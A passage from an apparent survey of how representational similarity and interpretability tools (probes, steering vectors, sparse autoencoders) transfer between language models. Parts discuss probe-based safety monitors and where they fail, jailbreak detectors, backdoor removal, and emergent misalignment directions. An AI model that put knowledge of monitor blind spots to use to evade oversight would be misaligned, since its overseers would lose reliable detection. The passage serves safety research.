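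The usefulness of a similarity score depends on how widely the networks' behaviour varies. A score may well reveal that a network has learned a shortcut or failed to train, though accuracy on suitable test data often would too. For two good networks trained with the same recipe, these correlations suggest that a score will rarely help predict how often they disagree. Running both networks on the same inputs measures this directly.

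### Language models that disagree

*Convergence Without Understanding* compares the same pair of networks on different inputs, whereas the benchmarks discussed so far compare different pairs on the same inputs. The study gave language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded their activations at the last token of each question. Most of its results come from the 91 pairs formed by 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters were used to check whether the results held at larger scale. For each pair, the researchers grouped the problems by the two models' answers, then computed CKA for each group over 11 middle layers.

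| Problems on which the two models gave | CKA |
|---|---|
| the same answer | 0.906 |
| different answers | 0.951 |
| two correct answers | 0.897 |
| two wrong answers | 0.959 |
| one correct and one wrong answer | 0.935 |

If CKA tracked agreement, it should be higher on the problems where the models agree more, but it is lower. Splitting the problems by difficulty gave a similar result. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The two splits probably overlap, because models that solve a problem give the same answer, while models that get a hard problem wrong can give different wrong answers.

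The researchers' explanation is that attention, which determines how much a language model draws on each earlier word, spreads out more evenly when a problem is hard. Each model then takes in roughly an average of the whole question, which leaves less room for models to process it differently. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved (average correlation −0.43). This is consistent with their explanation, but they didn't test whether changing the attention would change similarity.

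CKA was clearly higher on hard problems than on easy ones in only two of the four subjects, science (a gap of 0.110) and misconceptions (0.084). The gap was negligible for common sense (0.007). In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they proposed this explanation after the fact and say it needs separate testing.

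Over all 800 problems, CKA was unexpectedly higher between models with random weights, averaging 0.864, than between trained models, averaging 0.612. The researchers conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared Transformer design and that training makes models less similar. This fits the high CKA that Davari and colleagues found between the early layers of trained and untrained image classifiers. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that high CKA between language models indicates that they have learned the same things.

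CKA falls from 0.875 before the decision layers to 0.274 after them, which looks like the best evidence that models process similar inputs in different ways. But the "decision" layer is the first where a probe predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly, and the model may not settle on an answer there. The study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274.

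#### Could small groups explain the high scores?

CKA is inflated here because these models have thousands of units per layer, far more than the number of problems in each group. With 4,096 units, a common width for models of this size, unrelated random activations would score about 0.953 on 201 problems and 0.948 on 224. Every CKA in the difficulty comparison is below what such activations could produce.

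Real activations are less affected, because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. The effect then depends on the effective dimension (the participation ratio from the theorem of Davari and colleagues) rather than the number of units. With an effective dimension of 50, unrelated activations would score only about 0.20 on 201 problems. Whether the reported values are trustworthy therefore depends on how evenly the activations' variance is spread across directions.

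Inflation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between hard and easy problems, because the groups are about the same size and random activations would show a gap of only 0.005, compared with the observed 0.067. It could contribute if activations on hard problems spread over more directions. The study also compared the groups using the overlap between each problem's five nearest neighbours, which small groups barely inflate. This overlap was again higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584). It was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), which supports the result for untrained models.

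Group size could more easily distort the comparison between same and different answers, because the sizes of the groups vary from pair to pair. For example, if two models with 4,096 units per layer give the same answer to 500 problems and different answers to 300, noise spread evenly over all the units would produce a CKA of 0.89 on the first group and 0.93 on the second. That gap is almost as large as the observed one and in the same direction. But if the effective dimension were 50 and the true CKA 0.9, both groups would score about 0.91, and group size would explain almost none of the observed gap.

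The researchers acknowledge that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of inputs to units, and cite centring the activations and the neighbour check as safeguards. Centring is already part of CKA and doesn't remove the inflation caused by this ratio. Drawing the same number of problems for both groups would make the comparison fairer, and using the unbiased version of CKA or a correction based on shuffled rows would correct the inflation.

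The mix of subjects could also matter. The 800 problems come from four different sources, and broad differences between subjects can raise CKA, just as differences between dogs and cars do in image datasets. If the problems two models disagree on have a different mix of subjects from those they agree on, the two CKA scores will differ for that reason alone. Repeating the comparison within each subject would remove this effect, but the groups would be even smaller, with at most 200 problems to divide between them.

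## Moving probes, steering vectors and features between models

Building a probe or a steering vector takes labelled examples and a good deal of testing, and the result works only in the model it came from. Both are lists of numbers with one entry per unit, and units don't correspond from one model to another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) swapped probes without translation between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. The probes did no better than chance.

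If two models represent a property similarly, a tool built for one, such as a probe or steering vector, should work in the other after a simple translation. Moving tools between models is therefore a practical test of similarity. A probe that reads the property correctly in the second model provides correlational evidence. It shows that the model's activations encode the property in the expected place, but the model may not use it. A steering vector provides causal evidence, because researchers change the activations and see whether the outputs change too.

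### Translating a tool

Most studies fit a map between the two models:

1. Run the same texts through both models and record one layer of each. The texts need no labels.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's, usually by ridge regression.
3. Build the tool on the first model, using labelled examples.
4. Translate the tool with the map and apply it to the second model without further training.

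This is the direct matching of the stitching experiments, with no training on the task.

The fourth step differs between probes and steering vectors. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a steering vector is a displacement, so the map from A to B carries it forward. To use a probe on model B, one has to translate B's activations back into A's terms, which amounts to multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the reverse map:

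steering vector in B = M(A→B) × steering vector in A

probe in B = M(B→A)ᵀ × probe in A

Suppose A's activations for an input are (s, n), and B has the same two features with the first ten times as large, so its activations are (10s, n). Adding (1, 0) to A's activations corresponds to adding (10, 0) to B's. A probe on A with weights (1, 1) gives the score s + n. The map from B back to A divides the first unit by ten, so the probe's weights on B are (0.1, 1), and its score is again s + n. Mapping the probe like a steering vector would instead give weights (10, 1) and a score of 100s + n, which barely reflects n. If the map is a rotation, as in *Plato's Key*, the two rules give the same result because a rotation's transpose is its inverse.

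Researchers usually score probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1, so researchers often subtract 0.5 before comparing probes. If a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.9 and a probe carried over from another model has 0.8, the carried probe keeps 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the above-chance AUROC. By this measure, probes that Sadeghi and Becker carried into Gemma-3-12B kept 86% to 91% under the correct rule and between −10% and 17% under the rule for steering vectors. A failed transfer may therefore result from using the wrong rule rather than from a difference between the models.

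The other method needs no map. Researchers choose a few hundred texts as anchors and run them through both models. They then describe each new input by how far its activations lie from those of every anchor in the same model. Bakker and Louizos measure the distance as an angle:

distance to anchor a = arccos( h(x) · h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) )

Here h(x) is the activation vector for input x. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's width, and the 17th angle always refers to the same anchor text. A probe trained on these lists in one model can work on lists from another model without modification. Each list is much like one row of the similarity tables that RSA compares, so the method relies directly on the kind of structure that RSA and CKA measure. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026)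 similarly uses shared anchor coordinates to compare behavioural directions across model families.

### Probes that read through anchors

Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list before computing the angles, so they don't have to guess which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Their probes predict which option of a multiple-choice question is correct, whether a reply is unsafe, and whether a half-written solution to a maths problem will turn out right. For each target model, they picked the source whose probe had done best on the other models for which they had labels. The results, with AUROC as a percentage, were:

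| Task | Model's own anchored probe | Probe from another model | Above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, two options | 96.2 | 96.2 | 100% |
| SciQ (science questions), two options | 99.4 | 99.3 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 89.1 | 73.1 | 59% |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 94.9 | 86.4 | 81% |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 87.5 | 83.6 | 90% |
| Maths solutions, after 128 tokens | 81.8 | 78.0 | 88% |

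Probes moved between models keep at least 85% on average within each group of tasks, but not on every task. The clear exception is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the average AUROC was 72.5 without the step of picking a good source.

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B, which was the least accurate model on those questions. Its own probe worked well, but every probe from another model performed close to chance. Across 36 combinations of target and question set, probes transferred better into models that answered more accurately. This makes sense if less accurate models hold information about the right option but arrange it differently.

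GPT-OSS-20B is a sharper example of the same thing. Probes for correct maths solutions had an AUROC of 52.4 when transferred from other models, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 78.5. On multiple-choice questions, transferred probes reached 94.4 on the same model. No single score for its similarity to other models could have predicted both results. Unlike the other models in the maths test, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts. Bakker and Louizos suspect this may matter, but they can't separate its effect from that of other differences.

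Transfer can also depend on which model the probe comes from. A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 94.8 on MMLU when moved to the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained on the larger model. Probes moved from the larger model to the smaller one scored near chance, partly because even the small model's own probe reached only 68.2. Symmetric scores such as CKA and Procrustes distance couldn't have distinguished these two cases.

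Bakker and Louizos leave finding a score that predicts failures to future work, but one of their checks connects transfer to similarity structure. They hid which anchor was which, then tried to match the anchors across models using only the distances between them. This recovered 20.7% of the matches, compared with 0.16% by chance, and probes using the resulting partly scrambled anchor lists kept more than 90% of their AUROC. The models must therefore arrange the anchor texts in broadly similar ways, and the probes mostly need that broad arrangement.

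AUROC can also understate the losses that matter for a monitor, since a monitor run on millions of conversations needs a low false-alarm rate. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses when they measured how many cases a probe caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%. For safety monitoring on model families that played no part in choosing the probes, AUROC ranged from 57.5 to 87.6. Some of these estimates are noisy because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' replies to the BeaverTails prompts were unsafe.

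### The map only covers the text it came from

A map between models is a set of regression coefficients, so it is unreliable outside the data used to fit it. Lee and Kondor (2026) demonstrate this in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* by moving the same probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Qwen-2.5-3B and changing only the unlabelled text used to fit the map.

| Text used to fit the map | Toxicity | Jailbreak attempts | Sentiment |
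|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.596 | 0.523 | 0.966 |
| Chatbot conversations, some of them toxic | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
| All the datasets together | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

The figures are AUROCs. With a map fitted on film reviews, the sentiment probe worked almost perfectly, while the probes for toxicity and for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to talk a model out of its rules) were close to useless. Film reviews contain praise and complaints but few threats or slurs, so the toxicity directions hardly varied in the fitting data and the regression could not learn to map them. The other rows show that a suitable map existed between the same models. Transfer results, like similarity scores, hold only for the kind of input used to obtain them.

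To address this problem, Lee and Kondor stack the weights of a bank of probes into one matrix and keep only the directions that at least one probe responds to. They then fit the map between those directions alone. For any new probe, they can use the source model alone to compute the in-span fraction, which is the share of the probe's squared weights that lies within the directions the bank covers. Over 18 concepts, this fraction had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.80 with the AUROC after transfer, depending on the target.

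The correlation is weaker evidence about the models than it looks. A probe with a low in-span fraction does badly partly because the method has discarded its direction. When Lee and Kondor mapped the full activations instead, three concepts left out of the bank still transferred with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95. They see this as a danger, since an ordinary map doesn't show which concepts it covers. The in-span fraction also doesn't always predict transfer. In one test, they removed the jailbreak probe from the bank, which reduced the probe's fraction to only 0.16. It still transferred at about 0.93, because probes for related concepts picked up much the same texts. A privacy probe with a slightly higher fraction, 0.21, did no better than chance.

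Some probes also carry over to a different model family. Probes moved from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B had AUROCs of 0.97 for sentiment, 0.93 for toxicity, 0.82 for content moderation, 0.77 for harmful content and 0.67 for jailbreak attempts. Lee and Kondor also trained classifiers that only count words, and these did better than the carried probes on jailbreak attempts (0.98) and content moderation (0.87). The jailbreak examples were especially easy to spot because every one contained at least one of 50 telltale words. When Lee and Kondor balanced the vocabulary of the toxic and harmless texts, the word-count classifier fell from 0.90 to 0.71, while a probe carried to Qwen-2.5-3B fell from 0.95 to 0.85. A carried probe can therefore detect more than vocabulary, but a high AUROC doesn't prove that it does.

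The transferred probes also selected the safest of eight replies that the target model wrote to each prompt. This reduced the share of harmful prompts that got a substantive answer from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral-7B. Selecting replies this way improves what users receive, but it still only tests whether the probes can read the model's representations, because it changes nothing inside the model.

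#### A score for coverage

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied the effect of the fitting text on a larger scale, with 110 ordered pairs of models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They carried a correctness direction, which ranks the candidate answers to a question, from one model to another. They measured recovery, the accuracy gained with the carried direction as a share of the accuracy gained with the target's own. They also carried a sentiment probe and reported its accuracy. The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%.

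| Text used to fit the map | Recovery, ARC science questions | Recovery, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled text from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The 16% is surprising because the 5,400 ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC. But those were questions alone, while the correctness direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer. The fitting text has to produce the kind of activations that the tool reads, not just cover the same topic.

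Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score. Ridge regression multiplies a tool's component along each principal direction of the source activations by v / (v + λ), where v is the sum of squared activations in that direction over the fitting text and λ is the regression's penalty. The coverage score c is the tool's length after this shrinking divided by its length before. Suppose half of a tool's squared length lies along a direction where v is 99 times λ, and the other half along a direction in which the activations never vary in the fitting text. The first component shrinks by 1%, the second becomes zero, and c is 0.99/√2 ≈ 0.70. In the four-input example, a map fitted on inputs for which s never changed would turn a probe for s into a list of zeros.

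They prove that if the two models correspond linearly wherever there is data, the angle θ between the carried tool and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Adding task text raised the average coverage of the ARC direction from 0.58 to 0.83, which at best lowers the bound from 55 degrees to 34. Over all pairs, maps and random seeds, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.71 with recovery on ARC, 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment.

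The models had an average CKA of 0.84 at mid depth, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the inputs. But CKA could not have predicted recovery, because it stays the same whichever text is used to fit the map. Recovery on ARC ranged from 16% to 88% depending on that text.

Coverage has the opposite weakness, since it gives little information about which pairs of models suit each other. To compare pairs, Armstrong and colleagues inserted mapped activations into the target model as it processed ordinary prompts and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. Pairs with smaller changes recovered more of the correctness gain (rank correlations of −0.64 on ARC and −0.53 on TruthfulQA). The most useful guide to a pair was therefore a test of interchangeability, a form of stitching scored by prediction agreement.

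### Steering vectors and learned features

The idea that linear maps could carry steering vectors came before most of this work on coverage. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose it as a general principle in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, for models that share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training data. They suppose that training data define a large set of universal features, and that each model keeps a compressed version of them. If z is the universal representation of an input, the source and target models have activations

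h_S = P_Sᵀz + b_S  and  h_T = P_Tᵀz + b_T

where P_S and P_T are the two compressions, and b_S and b_T are constants. Undoing the first compression and applying the second gives a linear map from h_S to h_T. But a model with fewer dimensions than z can't recover all of z from its own activations, so the map is exact only for features that the source model kept. A concept that only the larger model represents has nothing to carry it.

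To support the hypothesis, they compared sparse autoencoders for two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a layer's activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. Only a few features are active at a time. A linear map from one model's feature directions to the other's had a smaller error than the same procedure applied to random matrices. They then steered the 9-billion-parameter model with vectors from the smaller one, for instance to make it talk more about dogs. The steering test is better evidence for the hypothesis than the fit between feature directions, because it is causal and because a fit that is good on average can still miss a particular concept.

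Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole sparse autoencoders between models of the same family. They jointly trained a map up to the larger model and a map down to the smaller one, with a penalty to make each undo the other. The autoencoder weights that detect features behave like probes and go through the downward map. The weights that write features back into the activations behave like steering vectors and go through the upward map.

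The autoencoders carried over from the smaller model were better than random ones but clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model, partly because their features can only occupy as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Still, starting from a carried-over autoencoder reduced the computation needed to train a highly accurate one for Pythia-160M by about 30% to 50% compared with training from scratch. This suggests that the models share many features, but it doesn't show which ones.

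Chen and colleagues also transferred ordinary probes and steering vectors. Averaged over eight classification datasets, probes transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M. The steering vectors, one per language, changed the language in which a model replies, and were transferred from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 9-billion-parameter one. For each language, the transferred vector worked either about as well as the larger model's own or hardly at all, so an average over languages would hide this split.

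In one of the few studies to put a similarity score to practical use, Chen and colleagues used SVCCA to choose which layer of the larger model to pair with a given layer of the smaller one, always taking the layer with the highest score. This method assumes that the score predicts good transfer but doesn't test whether it does. The score also can't reflect the difference between the two directions of transfer. Feeding the smaller Gemma's activations into the larger model raised its prediction loss from 2.36 to 3.28, while the reverse raised the smaller model's loss only from 2.52 to 2.73.

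Other studies have gone beyond a single model family. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that a simple linear transformation is enough for steering vectors from one language model to control another. Its main comparison is with an unsteered model, so other vectors might have had some of the same effect. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025) used learned maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. According to Armstrong and colleagues, those maps were learned from each task's own data, so the data probably covered the tasks well.

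The largest jump in model size so far is within one family. *VERS* (2026) found a direction in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that makes it reason more briefly and second-guess itself less. When transferred with a ridge map, the direction had the same effect at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, though the researchers tuned its strength separately for each model. The project also included a pair of networks that describe the small model's activations in words and rebuild them from the description. These transferred much less well. The rebuilt activations accounted for 33% to 39% of the variance in two larger models, compared with 63% in the original. Describing activations in general requires the map to be accurate nearly everywhere, not just along one direction.

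### A direction can be good for reading and poor for steering

Even within one model, a probe can detect a property at a layer where that property has no effect on behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained probes at all 26 layers of a language model, and they were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing. Steering worked where the concept aligned with the model's output layer. Across four models and three kinds of task, a score for that alignment had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.93 with the size of the steering effect. A probe that transfers perfectly to another model may therefore detect something that the model doesn't use at that layer.

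Sadeghi and Becker explain why the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for steering. The simplest direction is the mean difference, the average activations on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A better probe also accounts for how much activations vary among texts of the same kind. Suppose the two averages differ by 1 in each of two units, but the variance among similar texts is 1 in the first unit and 100 in the second. The mean difference, (1, 1), gives an AUROC of about 0.56 because the second unit adds so much noise. Dividing each entry by its variance gives (1, 0.01) and an AUROC of about 0.76. But if later layers use both units, a push along (1, 0.01) barely moves the second, so it changes the model's behaviour less than a push along the mean difference.

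The experiments covered a range of directions between these two extremes, for truthfulness and sentiment, in three models from different families. Each push was adjusted to have the same small effect on the model's predictions for neutral text, so that the directions could be compared. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60, but it still steered the model.

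They then transferred the probes and steering vectors between all the models, using maps fitted on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, and compared each with the target model's own version. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. The steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases. At face value, this suggests the models are more alike in how a concept can be read from their activations than in how steering can change it.

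Sadeghi and Becker are rightly careful about this, because an AUROC close to 1 can hide losses in a carried probe. Measured by how far apart the two classes lie, the probes kept only 65% to 79% of their separation, and they were ahead of steering in 9 cases instead of 11. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than the neutral ones, explaining 13% to 47% of the variance against 48% to 70%. Given what Armstrong and colleagues found about coverage, some of the loss in steering probably comes from the choice of text.

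Neither the quality of the map nor the angle between the carried vector and the target's own predicted steering success well here. For truthfulness, the two pairs whose maps fitted the relevant texts best, Llama to Gemma and Qwen to Gemma, had the weakest steering, at 44% and 53%. Six pairs are too few to establish a trend, but a good fit did not guarantee strong steering. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet had 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's own vector probably points mostly along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a carried vector would not need to match them.

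The study also compares transfer with how far the models agree in their outputs, which few studies do. Sadeghi and Becker asked all three models 4,000 factual questions and built probes to detect questions that a model can't answer. The probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC after transfer. Yet the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, with a Cohen's kappa (the same chance correction as error consistency) of 0.56 to 0.65. So a probe for what one model doesn't know can also work in a model with different gaps in its knowledge. Steering towards "unknown" transferred much less evenly, with 30% to 79% of the effect of the target model's own vector.

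### Would any push have done the same?

A steering test needs a control, because a large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes. Agarwal (2026) steered each of five models with vectors translated from the other four (20 ordered pairs). According to the summary in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the translated vectors had a win rate of 71.0% at the best strength for each pair, compared with 68.0% for the models' own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. The difference between the translated vectors and the models' own isn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). The models' own vectors were also only 2.3 points ahead of the baseline, so the test had little ability to detect whether anything had transferred. In addition, a win rate measures only whether an effect occurred, not how large it was.

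In Agarwal's study, steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters but got worse below that. Armstrong and colleagues found no such drop in their two smallest target models (1 and 1.5 billion parameters) when they used a map with good coverage. Coverage may explain the difference, though the two studies also steered towards different things.

The most careful controls come from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) looked for a direction responsible for this in four model families and intervened on it to try to reduce the bad behaviour. Within a single model, the direction changed 21 to 51 of 115 responses, while random directions of the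 same size changed at most 2. The effect was clear in three of the four families.

After a ridge map from another family, the direction still reduced unwanted code in the target's replies by 13 to 46 points. But random directions, and directions at right angles to the real one, now did about as much, so the reduction gave no evidence that the two models share a direction for misalignment. The study also found that transfer between families was asymmetric, which no symmetric similarity score can fully explain.

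Armstrong and colleagues ran comparable controls and got the opposite result. They transferred a steering vector that makes a model decline requests, then counted how many harmless requests the target model declined. When they fitted the map between models on ordinary questions, the transferred vector had 54% of the effect of the target's own vector. When they added relevant text to the fitting data, it had 102%. Random vectors had at most 1%. So specific transfer between model families is possible, at least for this behaviour. The misalignment study may have used a map with poor coverage, or misalignment may not be one direction that different families share.

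*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives some support to the last possibility, because it shows that a misalignment direction can fail even between two versions of the same model. Soligo and colleagues (2025) had found that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and concluded that misalignment converges on one representation. In the newer study, one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B was trained on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing the medical copy's own misalignment direction from its activations made it behave better, but removing the direction from the insecure-code copy made it behave significantly worse. The two copies started from the same weights, so no map between them was needed, and poor coverage can't explain the failure.

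## Which kind of sameness a finding needs in order to carry over

Safety researchers study one model and hope the result holds for the next. A refusal rate, a probe, a steering vector and a circuit diagram describe different things about a network, so each needs a different kind of sameness between the models to carry over.

### Behavioural tests

A behavioural safety test gives a model prompts and counts its unsafe replies. The count depends only on the model's outputs, so it carries over to another model only if that model gives similar outputs on the same prompts. If every reply is either safe or unsafe, and two models differ in safety on a share d of the test prompts, their rates of unsafe replies differ by at most d. For example, if model A is unsafe on 1% of prompts and the two models differ on 3%, model B is unsafe on at most 4%.

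This holds only for the prompts on which someone measured d. If one ordinary request in a thousand is harmful, two models can agree on 99.9% of ordinary requests while one refuses every harmful request and the other complies with all of them. So d has to be measured on the harmful prompts, which means running model B on the test, and knowing d then saves only some of the grading.

Models with similar internals can still behave differently. Bakker and Louizos found that probes for unsafe replies often worked when moved between models. Yet Mistral-7B gave unsafe replies to 12.2% of the prompts in one test set, compared with 2.0% to 6.6% for the other models they monitored. Someone who had tested one of the others and assumed, because the probe transferred, that Mistral behaved the same way would have underestimated its rate by a factor of about two to six.

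### Monitors

A monitor built from a probe on one model carries over to a second model only if the second model encodes the property where the translated probe reads it. The two models don't have to behave alike. Equal task information isn't enough, because it only guarantees that a newly trained probe would work. The direct test is how many cases the translated probe detects in the second model at a false-alarm rate its users can tolerate.

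Two networks can agree in their predictions even when a finding about one does not carry over to the other. In the bird experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, a monitor for crest colour would have failed on the student trained with the KL divergence, although that student's predictions agreed with the teacher's.

A probe can transfer between two models even when the angle between their own probe directions is large. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) covers four model families. In each, a safety probe trained on the base model was about as accurate on two successors, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The angle between the models' own safety directions was a poor guide to whether the probe still worked. To see how this can happen, suppose two units always have the same value on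 the relevant texts. A probe that reads only the first unit and one that reads only the second are at right angles, yet they give identical scores on those texts.

The study has limits that matter for a real monitor. The probes were trained on only 450 prompts and did worst on harmless prompts that sound harmful. On one of the two test sets, they only slightly outperformed a classifier that saw just the words. The alarm threshold also had to be reset for each new dataset. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because adding 2 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but can push most harmless texts over a fixed threshold.

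### Interventions

A steering vector works only if later layers respond to the changed activations in the intended way. Carrying one over to a second model therefore requires the two models' representations to be interchangeable, at least along the vector's direction. The direct test is to translate the vector into the second model's activation space and apply it there, with random vectors as a control.

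Probe accuracy is a poor stand-in for steering performance, because a direction that is good for reading a concept can be poor for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison at ten depths in each model to check that this didn't depend on the layer. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions.

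A large effect on a model's output can also be mistaken for successful transfer. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, built steering vectors for sentiment and two other properties in one copy of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and added them unchanged to copies trained from other seeds. The vectors changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. They probably pointed in directions the other copies don't use for those properties, and so disrupted their predictions in general. McCann recommends rotating a vector into the new model's coordinates first, but these experiments tested only unrotated vectors.

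Even a well-translated intervention can have a different effect because the second model makes different mistakes. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know". They called an error uncertain if the model rarely repeated the same wrong answer when asked again, and confident if it nearly always did. Steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points on confident ones. If the gains were 30 points on uncertain errors and 4 on confident ones in each of two models, but 80% of the first model's errors were uncertain and only 20% of the second's, the same intervention would remove about 25% of the first model's errors and 9% of the second's.

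### Explanations of mechanism

Many explanations of a model's behaviour describe a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour. The components are often attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, or individual neurons. For such an explanation to carry over to another model, that model must take the same steps in the same causal order, though not necessarily with the same components. Agreement in outputs doesn't show this, because different procedures can produce the same outputs, as Quicksort and Mergesort do when they sort a list.

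It is harder to say when two mechanisms count as the same. A well-studied example is modular addition, in which a network learns to output the remainder of a + b after division by n. Trained networks place each number on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)) for some frequency f. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out two ways of combining the points that earlier researchers had identified. A "clock" network adds the angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. A "pizza" network simply adds the two points as vectors:

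sum of the two points = 2cos(πf(a − b)/n) × (cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n))

The result points in a direction that depends on a + b, as it should, but its length depends on a − b. When the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, the vectors almost cancel and this frequency provides hardly any signal, a weakness that clock networks don't have.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that clock and pizza networks follow the same abstract scheme. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly even intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out one answer. A finding stated at this level carries over from clock to pizza networks, but a prediction about which pairs of numbers will be difficult doesn't.

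#### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a claim about one model's mechanism might hold in other models. His best example is the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict the token that followed it.

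| Axis | What the models would share | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | components that do the same job | appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | when the component forms in training | similar trajectories |
| Positional | the layer, in absolute or relative terms | similar relative depth |
| Relational | how the component connects to others | depends on heads that attend to the previous token |
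| Configurational | the region of weight or activation space | none cited |

Trott tested two of these axes on a simpler component, "1-back" heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and measured the heads' attention to the previous token at 16 points in training. In all four sizes the heads formed after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, though slightly earlier and more sharply in larger models. Training curves from two seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 within one size and 0.95 between sizes. The location of the heads varied much more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

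Any two curves that rise once at about the same time will be strongly correlated, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Trott also measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so functional similarity remains untested.

Trott answers five objections. One is that interpretability only aims to describe particular models, so generalisation doesn't matter. He replies that the field does aim for general claims, and that it would be far more tractable if they held. Others are that his heads are simple and his models closely related, but he says generalisation should at least work in such an easy case. He agrees that the shortage of models with several published seeds makes the question hard to study, but thinks it is no less important. He largely accepts that the functional axis is the only strictly necessary one, and treats the others as extra evidence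 that two circuits are alike.

The most practically important objection is that researchers won't need to generalise from old models because automated tools will soon find the circuits in each new one. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how those circuits resemble one another. Recent work on circuit discovery supports him better than his own answer does, because it shows that the tools can return quite different circuits for the same model.

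#### Attention heads across seeds

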